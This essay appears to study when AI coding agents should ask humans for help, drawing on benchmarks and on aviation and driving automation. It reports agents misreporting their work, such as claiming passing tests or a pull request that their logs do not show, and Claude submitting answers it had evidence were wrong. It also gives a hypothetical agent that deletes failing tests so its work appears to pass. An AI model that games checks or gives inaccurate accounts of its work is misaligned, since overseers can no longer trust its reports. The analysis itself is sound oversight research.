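Some limits on an agent's work are as easy to measure as a car's speed. The developer's company could let its coding agent edit only the folder that holds the login code, use only test accounts, call only certain tools and spend at most $20 on computing. A separate program can check each action against these rules before the agent takes it, and the check works even if the language model has misunderstood the task. Most of Regulation 157's conditions for switching on the driving system have a plausible counterpart for agents.

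| Condition for automated lane keeping | Counterpart for the coding agent | What a program would check |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable type of road | Only files in the login folder | The file path before each edit |
| Speed within the permitted maximum | At most $20 spent on computing | The running total before each purchase |
| Driver belted and available | Someone available before any risky step | Whether the user has responded recently |
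| No fault that affects safety | A working backup | A trial restore before the task starts |
| Data recorder working | A complete log of the agent's actions | Whether new entries are appearing |

The distinction between planned and unplanned events also applies to AI agents. If a task ends with a release to customers that the agent isn't permitted to make, the agent will certainly have to ask, and it can do so while the developer is still at her desk. But if it discovers halfway through that the login code depends on a file in the payments folder, it can't ask any earlier than that. An agent can usually wait for an answer, so asking late mostly causes delay.

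A list of permitted tools gives less protection than a spending cap. A command line is a single tool, but it can run almost any program, so permitting it may let an agent bypass several of the other rules.

None of these rules would have caught the developer's problem with the old accounts. She told the agent to move the login code to a new library but didn't say whether those accounts should keep working. An agent could drop them while editing only permitted files with permitted tools. It would also pass every check if it wrongly believed that nobody used the old accounts any more. It would carry on without asking her, much as the test cars approached the overturned vehicle without giving a warning.

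Someone who anticipates a mistaken belief can sometimes write a check for it. A program could count the customers who logged in through the old scheme last month and stop the agent if there were any. Ambiguity is harder to check for. Engineers can put an overturned vehicle on a test track and agree on whether the car stopped for it, but no file records what the developer wanted, and she may not have thought about the old accounts until the agent asked.

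A company could add a cruder rule that the agent must ask before it removes support for anything. This would catch the case of the old accounts, but it would also flag many harmless removals, so the developer would spend more of her day answering questions. Drive Pilot's buyers had a similar complaint, that its cautious boundary let them look away from the road too rarely to be worth the price. If the company prefers fewer interruptions, it has to rely on the agent to notice when an instruction has two readings.

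## HiL-Bench and Claude Code: agents that decide when to ask

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice gaps in their instructions. It starts from 300 tasks that leading models could usually solve. Half ask for a change to a real program and half for a database query. Trained annotators created three to five gaps in each task by removing necessary information, making it ambiguous or contradicting it.

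In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". Another is about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. The annotators rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill by convention, such as how many times a program should retry a failed connection. To pass, an agent therefore has to resolve every gap and can't rely on sensible defaults.

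The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human. A second language model plays the human, comparing each question with a list of the planted gaps. The tool returns the exact answer if the question targets one of them and "irrelevant question" if it doesn't, so a vague request for more detail gets the agent no information. According to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agent's instructions mention a knowledgeable human collaborator and tell it to use the tool when it cannot find something out for itself.

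Most of the gaps become visible only after work has begun. When Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions but could not look at the database, its questions covered 11% of the gaps in the database tasks, compared with 61% when it had full access. If real gaps are similar, some of an agent's questions will arrive in the middle of the work, after the developer has turned to her email.

### How the benchmark scores questions

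An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, but its user might then be quicker doing the work alone. HiL-Bench therefore scores two quantities together. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that targeted a gap. The combined score is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 8%, and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

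### What the first models missed

Trinh and colleagues tested four models and reported pass@3, the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts. With all the information supplied, the models solved 75–89% of tasks. When they had to judge for themselves when to ask, they solved 4–24%. These were the results on the database tasks:

| Model | Solved with all facts given | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
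|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The coding results were worse. No model solved more than 10% of those tasks when it had to ask, and none asked about more than 37% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models know so many common programming patterns that they can always make a plausible guess. A missing business definition is easier to notice.

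The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely asked, and having the tool hardly changed the pattern of their mistakes. In one task, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using a column that, according to its reference material, did not exist in the database. Gemini asked more than six questions per database task, many of them too broad. Claude sometimes recognised a problem without acting on it. The researchers used another language model to sort the failures, and it classed 20 of Claude's failures on database tasks where it had the tool as pursuing the wrong goal or making something up. In eight of these, Claude had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway.

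The fall from 91% to 39% makes Claude look worse at asking than it was, because an agent can notice most of what is missing and still usually deliver the wrong result. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps, but it had to find all of them, and a database task had four on average. If it had a 61% chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts (0.61⁴). Given three attempts per task, it would find all four at least once on about 36% of tasks, which is close to the measured 39%.

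Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' October 2026 leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.67, MuseSpark 1.3 scored 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32. These appear to be pass@3 percentages, since the June edition ranked models that way. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are public, so some of the improvement may come from developers practising on similar tasks.

Users also normally get only one attempt. A model that solves 80% of tasks at least once in three independent attempts solves between 41% and 80% of tasks on a single attempt. The rate is 41% if all tasks are equally hard for it, and 80% if it always solves some tasks and never solves the others. The leaderboard doesn't show where Muse Wonder falls in this range, but even at 80% it would fail one task in five because of an unresolved gap or some other mistake.

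### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. Ask-F1 gives a single score at the end of a task, which provides little guidance on individual questions, so they rewarded each question as well. The model received 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also received the fraction of gaps it had asked about. An agent that asked about three of four gaps and asked one irrelevant question would receive 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.55.

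After training on 120 tasks of one kind, the model solved more of 30 tasks it had not seen, asked about more of the gaps in them, and wasted a smaller share of its questions. Training only on database tasks also improved performance on coding tasks, and vice versa, but these gains were smaller.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve. It may instead have learned only that something is always missing, since every training task contained at least three gaps. The better precision is some evidence against this, because an agent that merely asked more would probably have wasted more questions. But the reward penalizes wasted questions only lightly. In a task with four gaps, finding one more is worth 0.55, so an agent still gains if it wastes five questions to find it. Running the trained model on tasks with nothing missing would show how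 often it asks unnecessarily.

### What people reply

HiL-Bench's simulated human answers every well-aimed question in full, which real people often don't do. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as rostering nurses or routing delivery vans. In each task, an operator knows facts missing from the agent's records, such as that one vehicle must be back at the depot by 10:00. The agent can question the operator before submitting a plan, and can revise the plan up to twice if the operator rejects it.

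Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions and sent 321 replies. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. They left the fact out even though they had it in their notes and could see an automatic check of the plan. A language model playing the same role with simple instructions left the fact out of 7% of its replies.

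The participants were also role-playing, and a real dispatcher whose vans are about to leave might explain more, or be too busy to explain anything. The study's rules required participants to answer only questions about a specific object, which may have made them less forthcoming in general. Their brevity did little lasting harm in this setting. After revisions, 7.6% of plans were still impossible to carry out with human operators, compared with 6.1% with the language model.

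Tang and colleagues then tested four newer models with a simulated operator that imitated the human replies. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when the models had all the facts from the start. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, at 58%.

Ask2Decide also tests whether an agent asks about facts that matter. A solver, a program that searches for the best plan, calculates whether each hidden fact would change that plan. Most tasks include decoys, which have the same form as important facts but make no difference, such as the return time of a vehicle that would be back in time anyway. Before submitting a plan, three of the models learned 39–52% of the important facts and 32–41% of the decoys, while the fourth asked almost nothing.

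On 17 of the larger problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the decoys. It asked many questions without working out which answers could change its plan. HiL-Bench would not detect this weakness, because all the information missing from its tasks matters. However, it may be very hard to tell in advance which facts matter in a large scheduling problem. The people in this study played only the operator, so it is unclear whether human planners would have chosen better questions.

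### Why Claude Code stops

Both benchmarks plant gaps in every task, and nobody knows how common such gaps are in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. It divides the work into turns, each of which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

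Anthropic had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, and to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%. It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to get missing passwords or access in 12%, and to seek approval in 11%.

A program with fixed limits could trigger the requests for access and approval, which together make up 23% of Claude Code's questions. The choices and clarifications make up 48%, and they depend on the model recognising that there is more than one way to proceed. If these figures are typical, rules written in advance would replace only a minority of an agent's questions. The figures also cover only the questions Claude Code asked, so they leave out any ambiguity it missed.

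Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a blog post from the software company Cosmic. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks.

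Complex tasks probably also contain more to ask about. If they have four times as many gaps and the agent asks twice as often, it is finding a smaller share of them. Nobody counted the gaps, so we can't tell from the data whether this happened. Another limitation is that Claude judged how complex each task was, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

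The median turn length was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September and more than 45 minutes in early January, then became somewhat shorter. The developer's forty-minute run would have been close to this extreme. After a typical turn, the user has had little time to lose track of the work, so findings about people who are out of the loop apply mainly to long turns. Long turns are a small share of all turns but a larger share of the agent's working time, and they may have become more common since.

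### When asking is worth the cost

An agent that detects its own uncertainty still has to decide whether asking is worth a person's time. Suppose its next action has probability p of being wrong, and an error would do harm C. A person can review the action with effort R and will catch a fraction q of errors.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected cost is pC. If it escalates, the company pays R for the review, and the errors that the reviewer misses still cost p(1 − q)C on average. Escalating is cheaper when R + p(1 − q)C is less than pC, which simplifies to

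p × q × C > R

Say the developer's agent is about to delete the code for the old accounts because the accounts seem unused. The agent has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong deletion would cost the company $1,000. The developer's time costs $80 an hour and she needs fifteen minutes to check, so the review costs $20. If she catches every error, q is 1 and the review prevents 0.05 × 1 × 1,000 = $50 of expected loss. That is more than the review costs, so the agent should ask.

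If she catches only a quarter of errors, q is 0.25 and the $20 review prevents $12.50 of expected loss. Asking first then has an expected cost of $57.50, compared with $50 for acting alone. At these prices, she would have to catch at least 40% of errors for the review to be worthwhile.

Longer reviews cost more but usually catch a larger share of errors. Under the rule, a ten-second glance, which costs about 22 cents, is worthwhile even if it catches only one error in a hundred. The rule leaves out the cost of interrupting the reviewer's other work, which may be much greater, and assumes that she never rejects a correct action.

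When the agent asks a question instead of requesting a review, q is the share of errors that the answer prevents. In Ask2Decide, 43% of first replies after wrong plans omitted the necessary fact. If the same share did so here and every other reply prevented the error, q would be 0.57. One question would then prevent $28.50 of expected loss and cost $20, a much smaller margin than if every reply prevented the error. The agent could ask again, but that would take more of her time.

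The agent also has to estimate p. If the true risk is 5% but the agent estimates 1%, it values a perfect review at $10, less than the $20 the review costs, and acts alone. Over 100 such actions, it would make about five errors costing $5,000 in total, while reviewing every action would have cost $2,000. If the reviewer catches only a quarter of errors, the same overconfidence adds no cost, because acting alone is cheaper even at the true 5% risk.

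An agent is well calibrated if its estimates match how often it is wrong, but calibration is not enough if it gives every action the same estimate. Suppose 90 of the 100 actions are certain to be right and the other ten each have a 50% chance of being wrong, so the average risk is still 5%. If the reviewer catches only a quarter of errors (q = 0.25), an agent that rates every action at 5% never asks, and its errors cost $5,000 on average. An agent that can identify the ten risky actions asks about those, because each review saves an expected 0.5 × 0.25 × $1,000 = $125 and costs $20. Its total expected cost is $3,950.

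### Models with different thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule for a reviewer who never makes mistakes. With such a reviewer, an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − R/C, which is 98% in the developer's example. They then tested the thresholds at which eight models escalated.

Each model predicted an outcome, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, and then chose to act on the prediction or escalate. In the main test, the model also received a statistic indicating how reliable a prediction was likely to be, for example that 91% of applicants with a certain credit score had been approved. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

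For GPT-5-mini this threshold was 53%, so it acted on predictions barely more likely to be right than wrong. For the smaller GPT-5-nano it was 91%. In the Qwen3.5 family the larger model was more cautious, with a threshold of 81% compared with 56% for the smaller one. The estimate for Llama 3.3 70B was over 100%, so it tended to escalate even when it was almost certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold.

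The models in this test had no information about costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But a company that switched models could receive far more or far fewer questions without changing its instructions.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated how accurate each model took itself to be by removing the statistic and comparing how often the model escalated with how often it had escalated at known levels of accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy was 80% on average, close to its actual 78%, but in individual situations the estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low or 27 points too high. Like the agent that rates every action at 5%, it could be about right on average and still ask about the wrong things.

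Instructions helped some models. When GPT-5-mini was told that the penalty for an error was four times that for an escalation, and was given more room to reason, it chose the option with the lower expected penalty 87% of the time instead of 65%. Training a small Qwen model on worked examples of the expected-penalty calculation raised its score to almost 100%, including on a kind of decision that wasn't in its training. But this model was still given the accuracy statistic. Without it, the model generated accuracy figures that had no basis, and its score fell to about 84%. The training improved how the model used p but didn't give it a reliable way to estimate p, and nobody supplies p in the developer's case.

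### When the faulty part has to report the fault

The water sensor in Drive Pilot's wheel arch works even if the car's software has misjudged the traffic. An agent usually has no separate sensor for detecting that it has misread an instruction. The model that misread the instruction also has to estimate how likely it is to have misread it, so the same mistake can make the work wrong and keep the agent from asking for help.

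Cars can fail in this way too, as the two in Chengdu did with the overturned vehicle. But sensors and maps can check many of a car's limits independently of its driving software. The driver of an approved Level 3 car can therefore take silence to mean that the conditions the car checks are still met. A coding agent's silence may mean either that it found no ambiguity or that it missed one.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, simulated an agent that passes a task to a stronger model when its estimated chance of success falls too low. When Shaikh disguised 30% of the tasks that the agent was going to fail, so that they produced the same signals as its successes, the share of correct final answers fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also escalated 37% of tasks instead of 47%, which would look like improvement to anyone tracking only its escalation rate.

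A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because the disguised failures look exactly like successes and catching them means escalating the successes too. Shaikh built the simulation to behave this way, so it shows why a stricter threshold fails but doesn't measure how often real agents are confidently wrong. The GPT models' results on HiL-Bench suggest that the problem is real. Their failures mostly began with a wrong assumption, and a tool for asking questions helps little when the model doesn't realize it needs to ask.

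A company can have someone review a random sample of the actions the agent took without asking, which gives some evidence from outside the model of how often those actions are wrong. If the reviewer finds 10 errors in 200 actions, the error rate appears to be 5%. But if reviewers catch only a quarter of errors, the sample probably contained about 40, and the true rate is closer to 20%.

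## Air France 447: control returned with faulty information

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Just over four minutes earlier, the autopilot had disconnected because the aircraft's speed measurements no longer agreed. The autopilot was right to disconnect, unlike an agent that misreads an instruction and carries on. But the pilots who took over were reading instruments that depended on the same faulty measurements. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the flight from recorders recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

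### How ice led to a stall

An A330 has three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Its computers calculate speed from that pressure. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably entered the probes faster than the heaters could melt them. A blocked probe makes the aircraft seem slower than it is. In one example in the report, an aircraft flying at 272 knots would show a speed of 97 knots. This kind of icing usually clears within a minute or two.

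When the measured speeds stopped matching, the autopilot disconnected, and then so did the system that controls engine thrust. The flight computers switched to a mode that does not prevent a stall. A stall happens when the angle at which a wing meets the air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep and the wing loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

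| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | The stall warning sounded briefly |
| 11 seconds | The second copilot said "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display was correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays were correct and agreed |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned |
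| 1 minute 40 seconds | The stall warning stopped, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea |

When the continuous stall warning began, the copilot who was flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and then fell, still stalled.

The sensors that measure angle of attack need enough airflow to work, so the A330's computers discard their readings when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. The warning stopped because it depends on those readings. By this stage the ice had cleared, but the stall itself was driving the measured speeds below that limit. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he responded by pulling up again, which silenced it.

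The copilots had far less than four minutes to save the aircraft. The BEA thinks that after about two minutes, only a crew with a very clear understanding of the situation might have recovered. Even so, the 46 seconds before the continuous warning are more than four times the ten seconds that a driver normally gets under Regulation 157. The copilots could not work out the fault in that time, but they may not have needed to work it out to keep the aircraft stable. In a simulation of this period without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left, and its altitude and nose angle changed little. Small corrections to keep the wings level would probably have given the copilots time to think.

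### Surprise

Startle is a fast bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud noise. Surprise is the recognition that events do not match expectations, and it can occur without startle. The copilots probably experienced both when an alarm sounded and the aircraft began to roll while they were cruising at night.

The BEA attributes the abruptness of the pilot's first nose-up input to startle, emotional shock and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. It could not establish why he kept pulling up. He may have been preoccupied with the aircraft's rolling, or acting on an earlier wish to climb out of the clouds.

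All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. In that exercise, the speeds disagreed without setting off any fault messages. Over the Atlantic, the copilots faced a rapidly changing list of messages, and neither connected the lost speeds with the procedure they had practised.

An experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), described in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), suggests that this difficulty is common. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from regular training, both in the usual form and in less predictable circumstances. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the usual form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

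*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) tested how surprise affects recovery from a stall. Twenty airline pilots practised in predictable scenarios, then recovered from a stall both when they expected it and when they did not. The conference version, *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance* (2017), reports that pilots had significantly more difficulty following parts of the recommended recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

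An unexpected stall may alarm pilots, and it also requires them to recognise what is happening, which pilots expecting a stall already know. These experiments therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from stress and how much from having to recognise the stall.

Training pilots to recognise stalls may help. Landman (2023) compared pilots who responded immediately to stalls in training with pilots who let the stall develop first, and concluded that experiencing the stall's progression improved performance. The second group scored better on a test of recognising the signs of a stall, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

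The industry has also developed routines to help pilots regain their composure. Pilots who lose it may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind, according to a study published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. According to *Recovery from startle and surprise*, which surveyed pilots, researchers had previously tested such routines only in simulators. For *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten airline pilots about one such routine. Surveys and interviews can show whether pilots find a routine usable in a real cockpit, but not whether they fly better with it.

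### An incomplete picture of the aircraft

The copilots would also have lacked information even if they had stayed calm. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the fault display did not identify this as the cause. It listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and gave a maximum speed without a minimum. The BEA thinks this may have led the flying copilot to fear that the aircraft was going too fast. During the stall, he reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

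The cockpit also did not display the angle of attack, although an A330 in cruise is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning. The second copilot could not easily see how far his colleague was moving the control stick, so he may not have known why the aircraft was climbing.

The captain is the clearest example of someone out of the loop. When he returned, the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, the same altitude as when he left, but it had climbed 3,000 feet and fallen back while he was away. The copilots told him that they had lost control and did not understand the situation. To diagnose the problem, he would have needed to question them about the sequence of events, and there was hardly time.

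### One fault with several effects

In a common-cause failure, one event disables several parts that designers expected to fail separately. The A330's computers normally protect against a single bad probe by using the middle of the three measured speeds and rejecting one that differs too much from the others.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each probe fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one flight in a billion. But if ice blocks all three on one flight in 10,000, they fail together 100,000 times as often. A fourth probe of the same design would hardly help, because the same ice would probably block it too.

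On Air France 447, the ice affected the altitude reading and the stall warning as well as the autopilot and the speed displays. The computers use speed to correct the altitude reading, so the false speeds made the right-hand display show a false loss of about 330 feet. The BEA thinks the flying copilot may have pulled up partly to regain that altitude. The false speeds also cut short the first stall warning, because the angle of attack that triggers it depends on speed.

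The flight director was probably misleading too. It consists of two bars on each pilot's main display that show which way to steer. The bars vanished when the speeds disagreed and came back when two of them matched. About twenty seconds after the autopilot disconnected, they came back with a target climb of 6,000 feet a minute, roughly the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing by mistake, and just before the continuous stall warning they came back with a target of 1,400. The flying copilot probably followed the bars, which may have made the stall warning less believable.

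The displays of nose angle and engine power still worked because they did not depend on the probes. In Airbus's procedure for unreliable speeds, pilots switch off the automatic systems, then use these displays to set a nose angle and thrust known to keep the aircraft level. Neither copilot called for this procedure. They also did not recover when the speed displays became correct again, so the ice explains how the trouble started much better than why it continued.

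### What a single accident can prove

We know this flight in detail because it crashed, and an investigator who knows the outcome can see almost every step before it as a cause. To judge how dangerous the handback was, we also need to know what happened to crews who had the same fault and landed safely.

The BEA examined 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed readings in cruise on the A330 and the similar A340. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and nine crews received stall warnings. Every aircraft stayed within its safe flying limits. Most pilots held the nose at its cruising angle or descended.

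The investigators found no sign that any of these crews applied the procedure for unreliable speeds, and four crews failed to identify the problem. So misdiagnosis was common and usually harmless, but a long climb into a stall was unusual. We can't tell how unusual from so few cases, especially since the investigators could study only events with enough data. If one such event in ten ended in a crash, there would still be a 25% chance of 13 safe outcomes in a row (0.9¹³).

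Another crew had also reacted abruptly at first, however. In 2003, ice blocked at least two probes on an A330 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. But they pushed the nose down when the stall warnings sounded, and the plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

The Air France 447 accident shows that one fault can both disable the automation and mislead the people who take over, but a single accident is weak evidence that people generally fail in such situations.

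### Surprise and missing history in agent work

Physical startle probably plays little part in ordinary work with AI agents, because a question in a chat window poses no sudden danger. Someone who sees an agent deleting live data may well be startled, but there seem to be no experiments on this.

Surprise can occur without danger. The developer expects a finished job and finds a question about accounts she had forgotten. She has time to calm down and reread the question, so stress should affect her less than it affects a pilot. But she still has to recognise a problem she wasn't expecting.

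Employees who know that a training exercise contains an error only have to find it, but when they review an agent's work on the job, they first have to suspect that there is one. If the result Casner and colleagues found with pilots carries over, scores from such exercises will overstate how well people review real work. A company could check by adding harmless errors to ordinary reviews without announcing them.

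The captain's difficulty transfers more directly, since the developer also did not see what happened before she was called in. Unlike him, she usually has time to ask about it, but she has to ask the agent, which may have misunderstood what happened.

### A false premise in the login code

Suppose that in its third minute the coding agent checks whether anyone still uses the old accounts. It mistakenly queries the test database, which contains no real customers, gets a count of zero and notes that the old scheme is unused. Over the next 37 minutes it removes the code that supports the old accounts, deletes the tests for them and adds a comment explaining why. Then it asks the developer: "Nobody has used the old accounts in the last 90 days. Should I archive the records or delete them?"

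In fact, 2,300 customers logged in with old accounts last month, and the new code will lock them out whichever option the developer chooses. Before answering, she reads the agent's summary and the code comment, and sees that all the remaining tests pass. The tests all pass because the agent deleted the ones that would have failed. The summary, the comment and the test results all come from the query on the wrong database, so they aren't independent evidence that the accounts are unused.

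This kind of agreement has also misled pilots. In two of the 13 earlier cases, crews switched an autopilot back on while two of the measured speeds matched but were wrong.

More time doesn't help the developer if she spends it reading the agent's account. Asking the agent whether it is sure may not help either, since it may repeat the count. She would do better to ask where the number came from, or to check the database software's log, where she would see that the query went to the test database.

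She could also count the logins in the live database herself. That would take two minutes, or about $2.67 of her time at $80 an hour, and would almost certainly expose the mistake. A fifteen-minute review of the agent's account would cost $20 and probably miss it. But it is hard to know which premise to check, because forty minutes of work may rest on dozens of them and most will be true.

In some ways the developer is worse off than the pilots. The computers detected the ice because several speed measurements disagreed, but the agent made only one count, and nothing contradicted it. The probes also cleared by themselves, whereas the agent's note stays in its record and later work builds on it. If the developer gives the task and those notes to a second agent, it may start from the same false premise.

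Researchers have measured errors in agents' reports, but error counts don't show how often those errors mislead the person taking over. The closest evidence so far comes from the Magentic-UI participant who trusted an incorrect log of a pizza order and could have found the mistake by looking at the cart.

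## What an agent's report tells the person who inherits its task

When the developer comes back from her email, she will probably read the agent's closing message before she opens any of the nineteen files. A car's engineers decide in advance what the dashboard will show when the driver has to take over, but the language model that did the agent's work writes a new report each time and can leave out or misstate anything.

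Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work its reports cover. They studied 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, 83% of them with Claude Code. A session can leave three records: a plan the agent writes before or during the work, a self-report it writes at the end, and a log in which its software lists every tool call with the file or command involved. Because the agent does not write the log, researchers can check the plan and the report against it.

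The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich estimate that someone with only the report could recover about a fifth of the log. These last two figures depend heavily on how they counted.

### Three measures and a ten-action example

To compare prose with tool calls, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every planned step, action and claim into six types, such as reading, writing and executing a command. Their first measure is omission, the share of the log that the report leaves out:

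omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to / all actions in the log)

For recoverability, they gave a language model the report alone and asked it to list the types of action that the report implied. They then scored this list against the log with F1, the same kind of average that HiL-Bench uses for questions:

recoverability = 2 × matches / (length of the model's list + length of the log)

Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work:

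repair = share of claims that fit the plan in order − share of claims that fit the log in order

Suppose the developer's login job had taken only ten actions.

| Action | What the agent did | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Read the login code, the settings and the tests | Read |
| 4 | Counted the old accounts in the database | Execute |
| 5 | Moved the login code to the new library | Write |
| 6 | Changed the settings | Write |
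| 7 | Removed support for the old accounts | Write |
| 8 | Removed the tests for the old accounts | Write |
| 9 | Ran the remaining tests | Execute |
| 10 | Built the program | Execute |

The agent planned to read the login code, move it to the new library, run the tests and update the user guide. At the end it reported, "I moved the login code to the new library, ran the tests and updated the user guide," but it had not updated the guide.

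Two of the report's three claims match actions in the log (5 and 9), so omission is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A model reading the report would list write, execute, write. The log contains at least two writes and one execute, so all three match when order is ignored, and recoverability is 2 × 3 / (3 + 10) = 0.46. All three claims fit the plan, which contains those actions in that order. Only two fit the log, because no write comes after the test run, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33.

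The false claim about the guide raises the recoverability score. Without it, the model would list only write and execute, and the score would be 2 × 2 / (2 + 10) = 0.33. Recoverability counts types of action, so it can count an edit that never happened in place of one that did. A high score would not mean that the reader knew which files had changed.

### How far to trust the figures

The measure matches each claim to at most one action. If the developer's agent reported "I changed nineteen files", it would count one edit as mentioned and eighteen as omitted, even though she had learned of all nineteen. A report with four claims can cover at most four of 59 actions, so its omission rate cannot fall below 93%. The median omission rate in the study was 95%.

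The same arithmetic limits recoverability. A model that inferred one correct action from each of four claims would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13, and the median score was 0.14. Both results therefore mostly reflect how much shorter reports are than logs, a difference Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call inevitable. A good four-sentence summary would score little better than a bad one on either measure.

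"A fifth" is also a high estimate. It comes from the mean recoverability score of 0.20. If the model's list contained no mistakes, that score would mean it had recovered only 11% of the actions. The researchers told the model not to add steps just because a competent agent would plausibly have taken them. A developer who knows the project would add such steps automatically, so she might recover more than the model did, though she might also skim the message and recover less.

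Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, but this part of the study failed. Fixed rules decided whether the log supported a claim in 45% of cases, and a language model decided most of the rest. When a person judged 99 of the model's cases without seeing its verdicts, the two agreed on 56%, compared with about 45% expected by chance. The model accepted 67% of these claims, while the person accepted 36%. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the overall finding that 35% of claims lacked support, though they expect the true share to be higher because the model was too lenient.

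One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge code, but its log contained no such action. The agents may have believed their reports.

The plan measurement passed its check against human judgement. Agents dropped 28% of their planned steps on average. Repair was positive in 39% of the sessions with all three records and had a median of zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work (a correlation of 0.55).

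Some of this correlation could come from errors in classifying actions. If an agent edits a file by running a script, the study may count the action as executing instead of writing. The planned edit then appears to be missing from the log, and an accurate report of the edit appears to match only the plan. Adjusting for the lengths of the three records barely changed the result, but it would not remove errors of this kind.

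### When an omission does no harm

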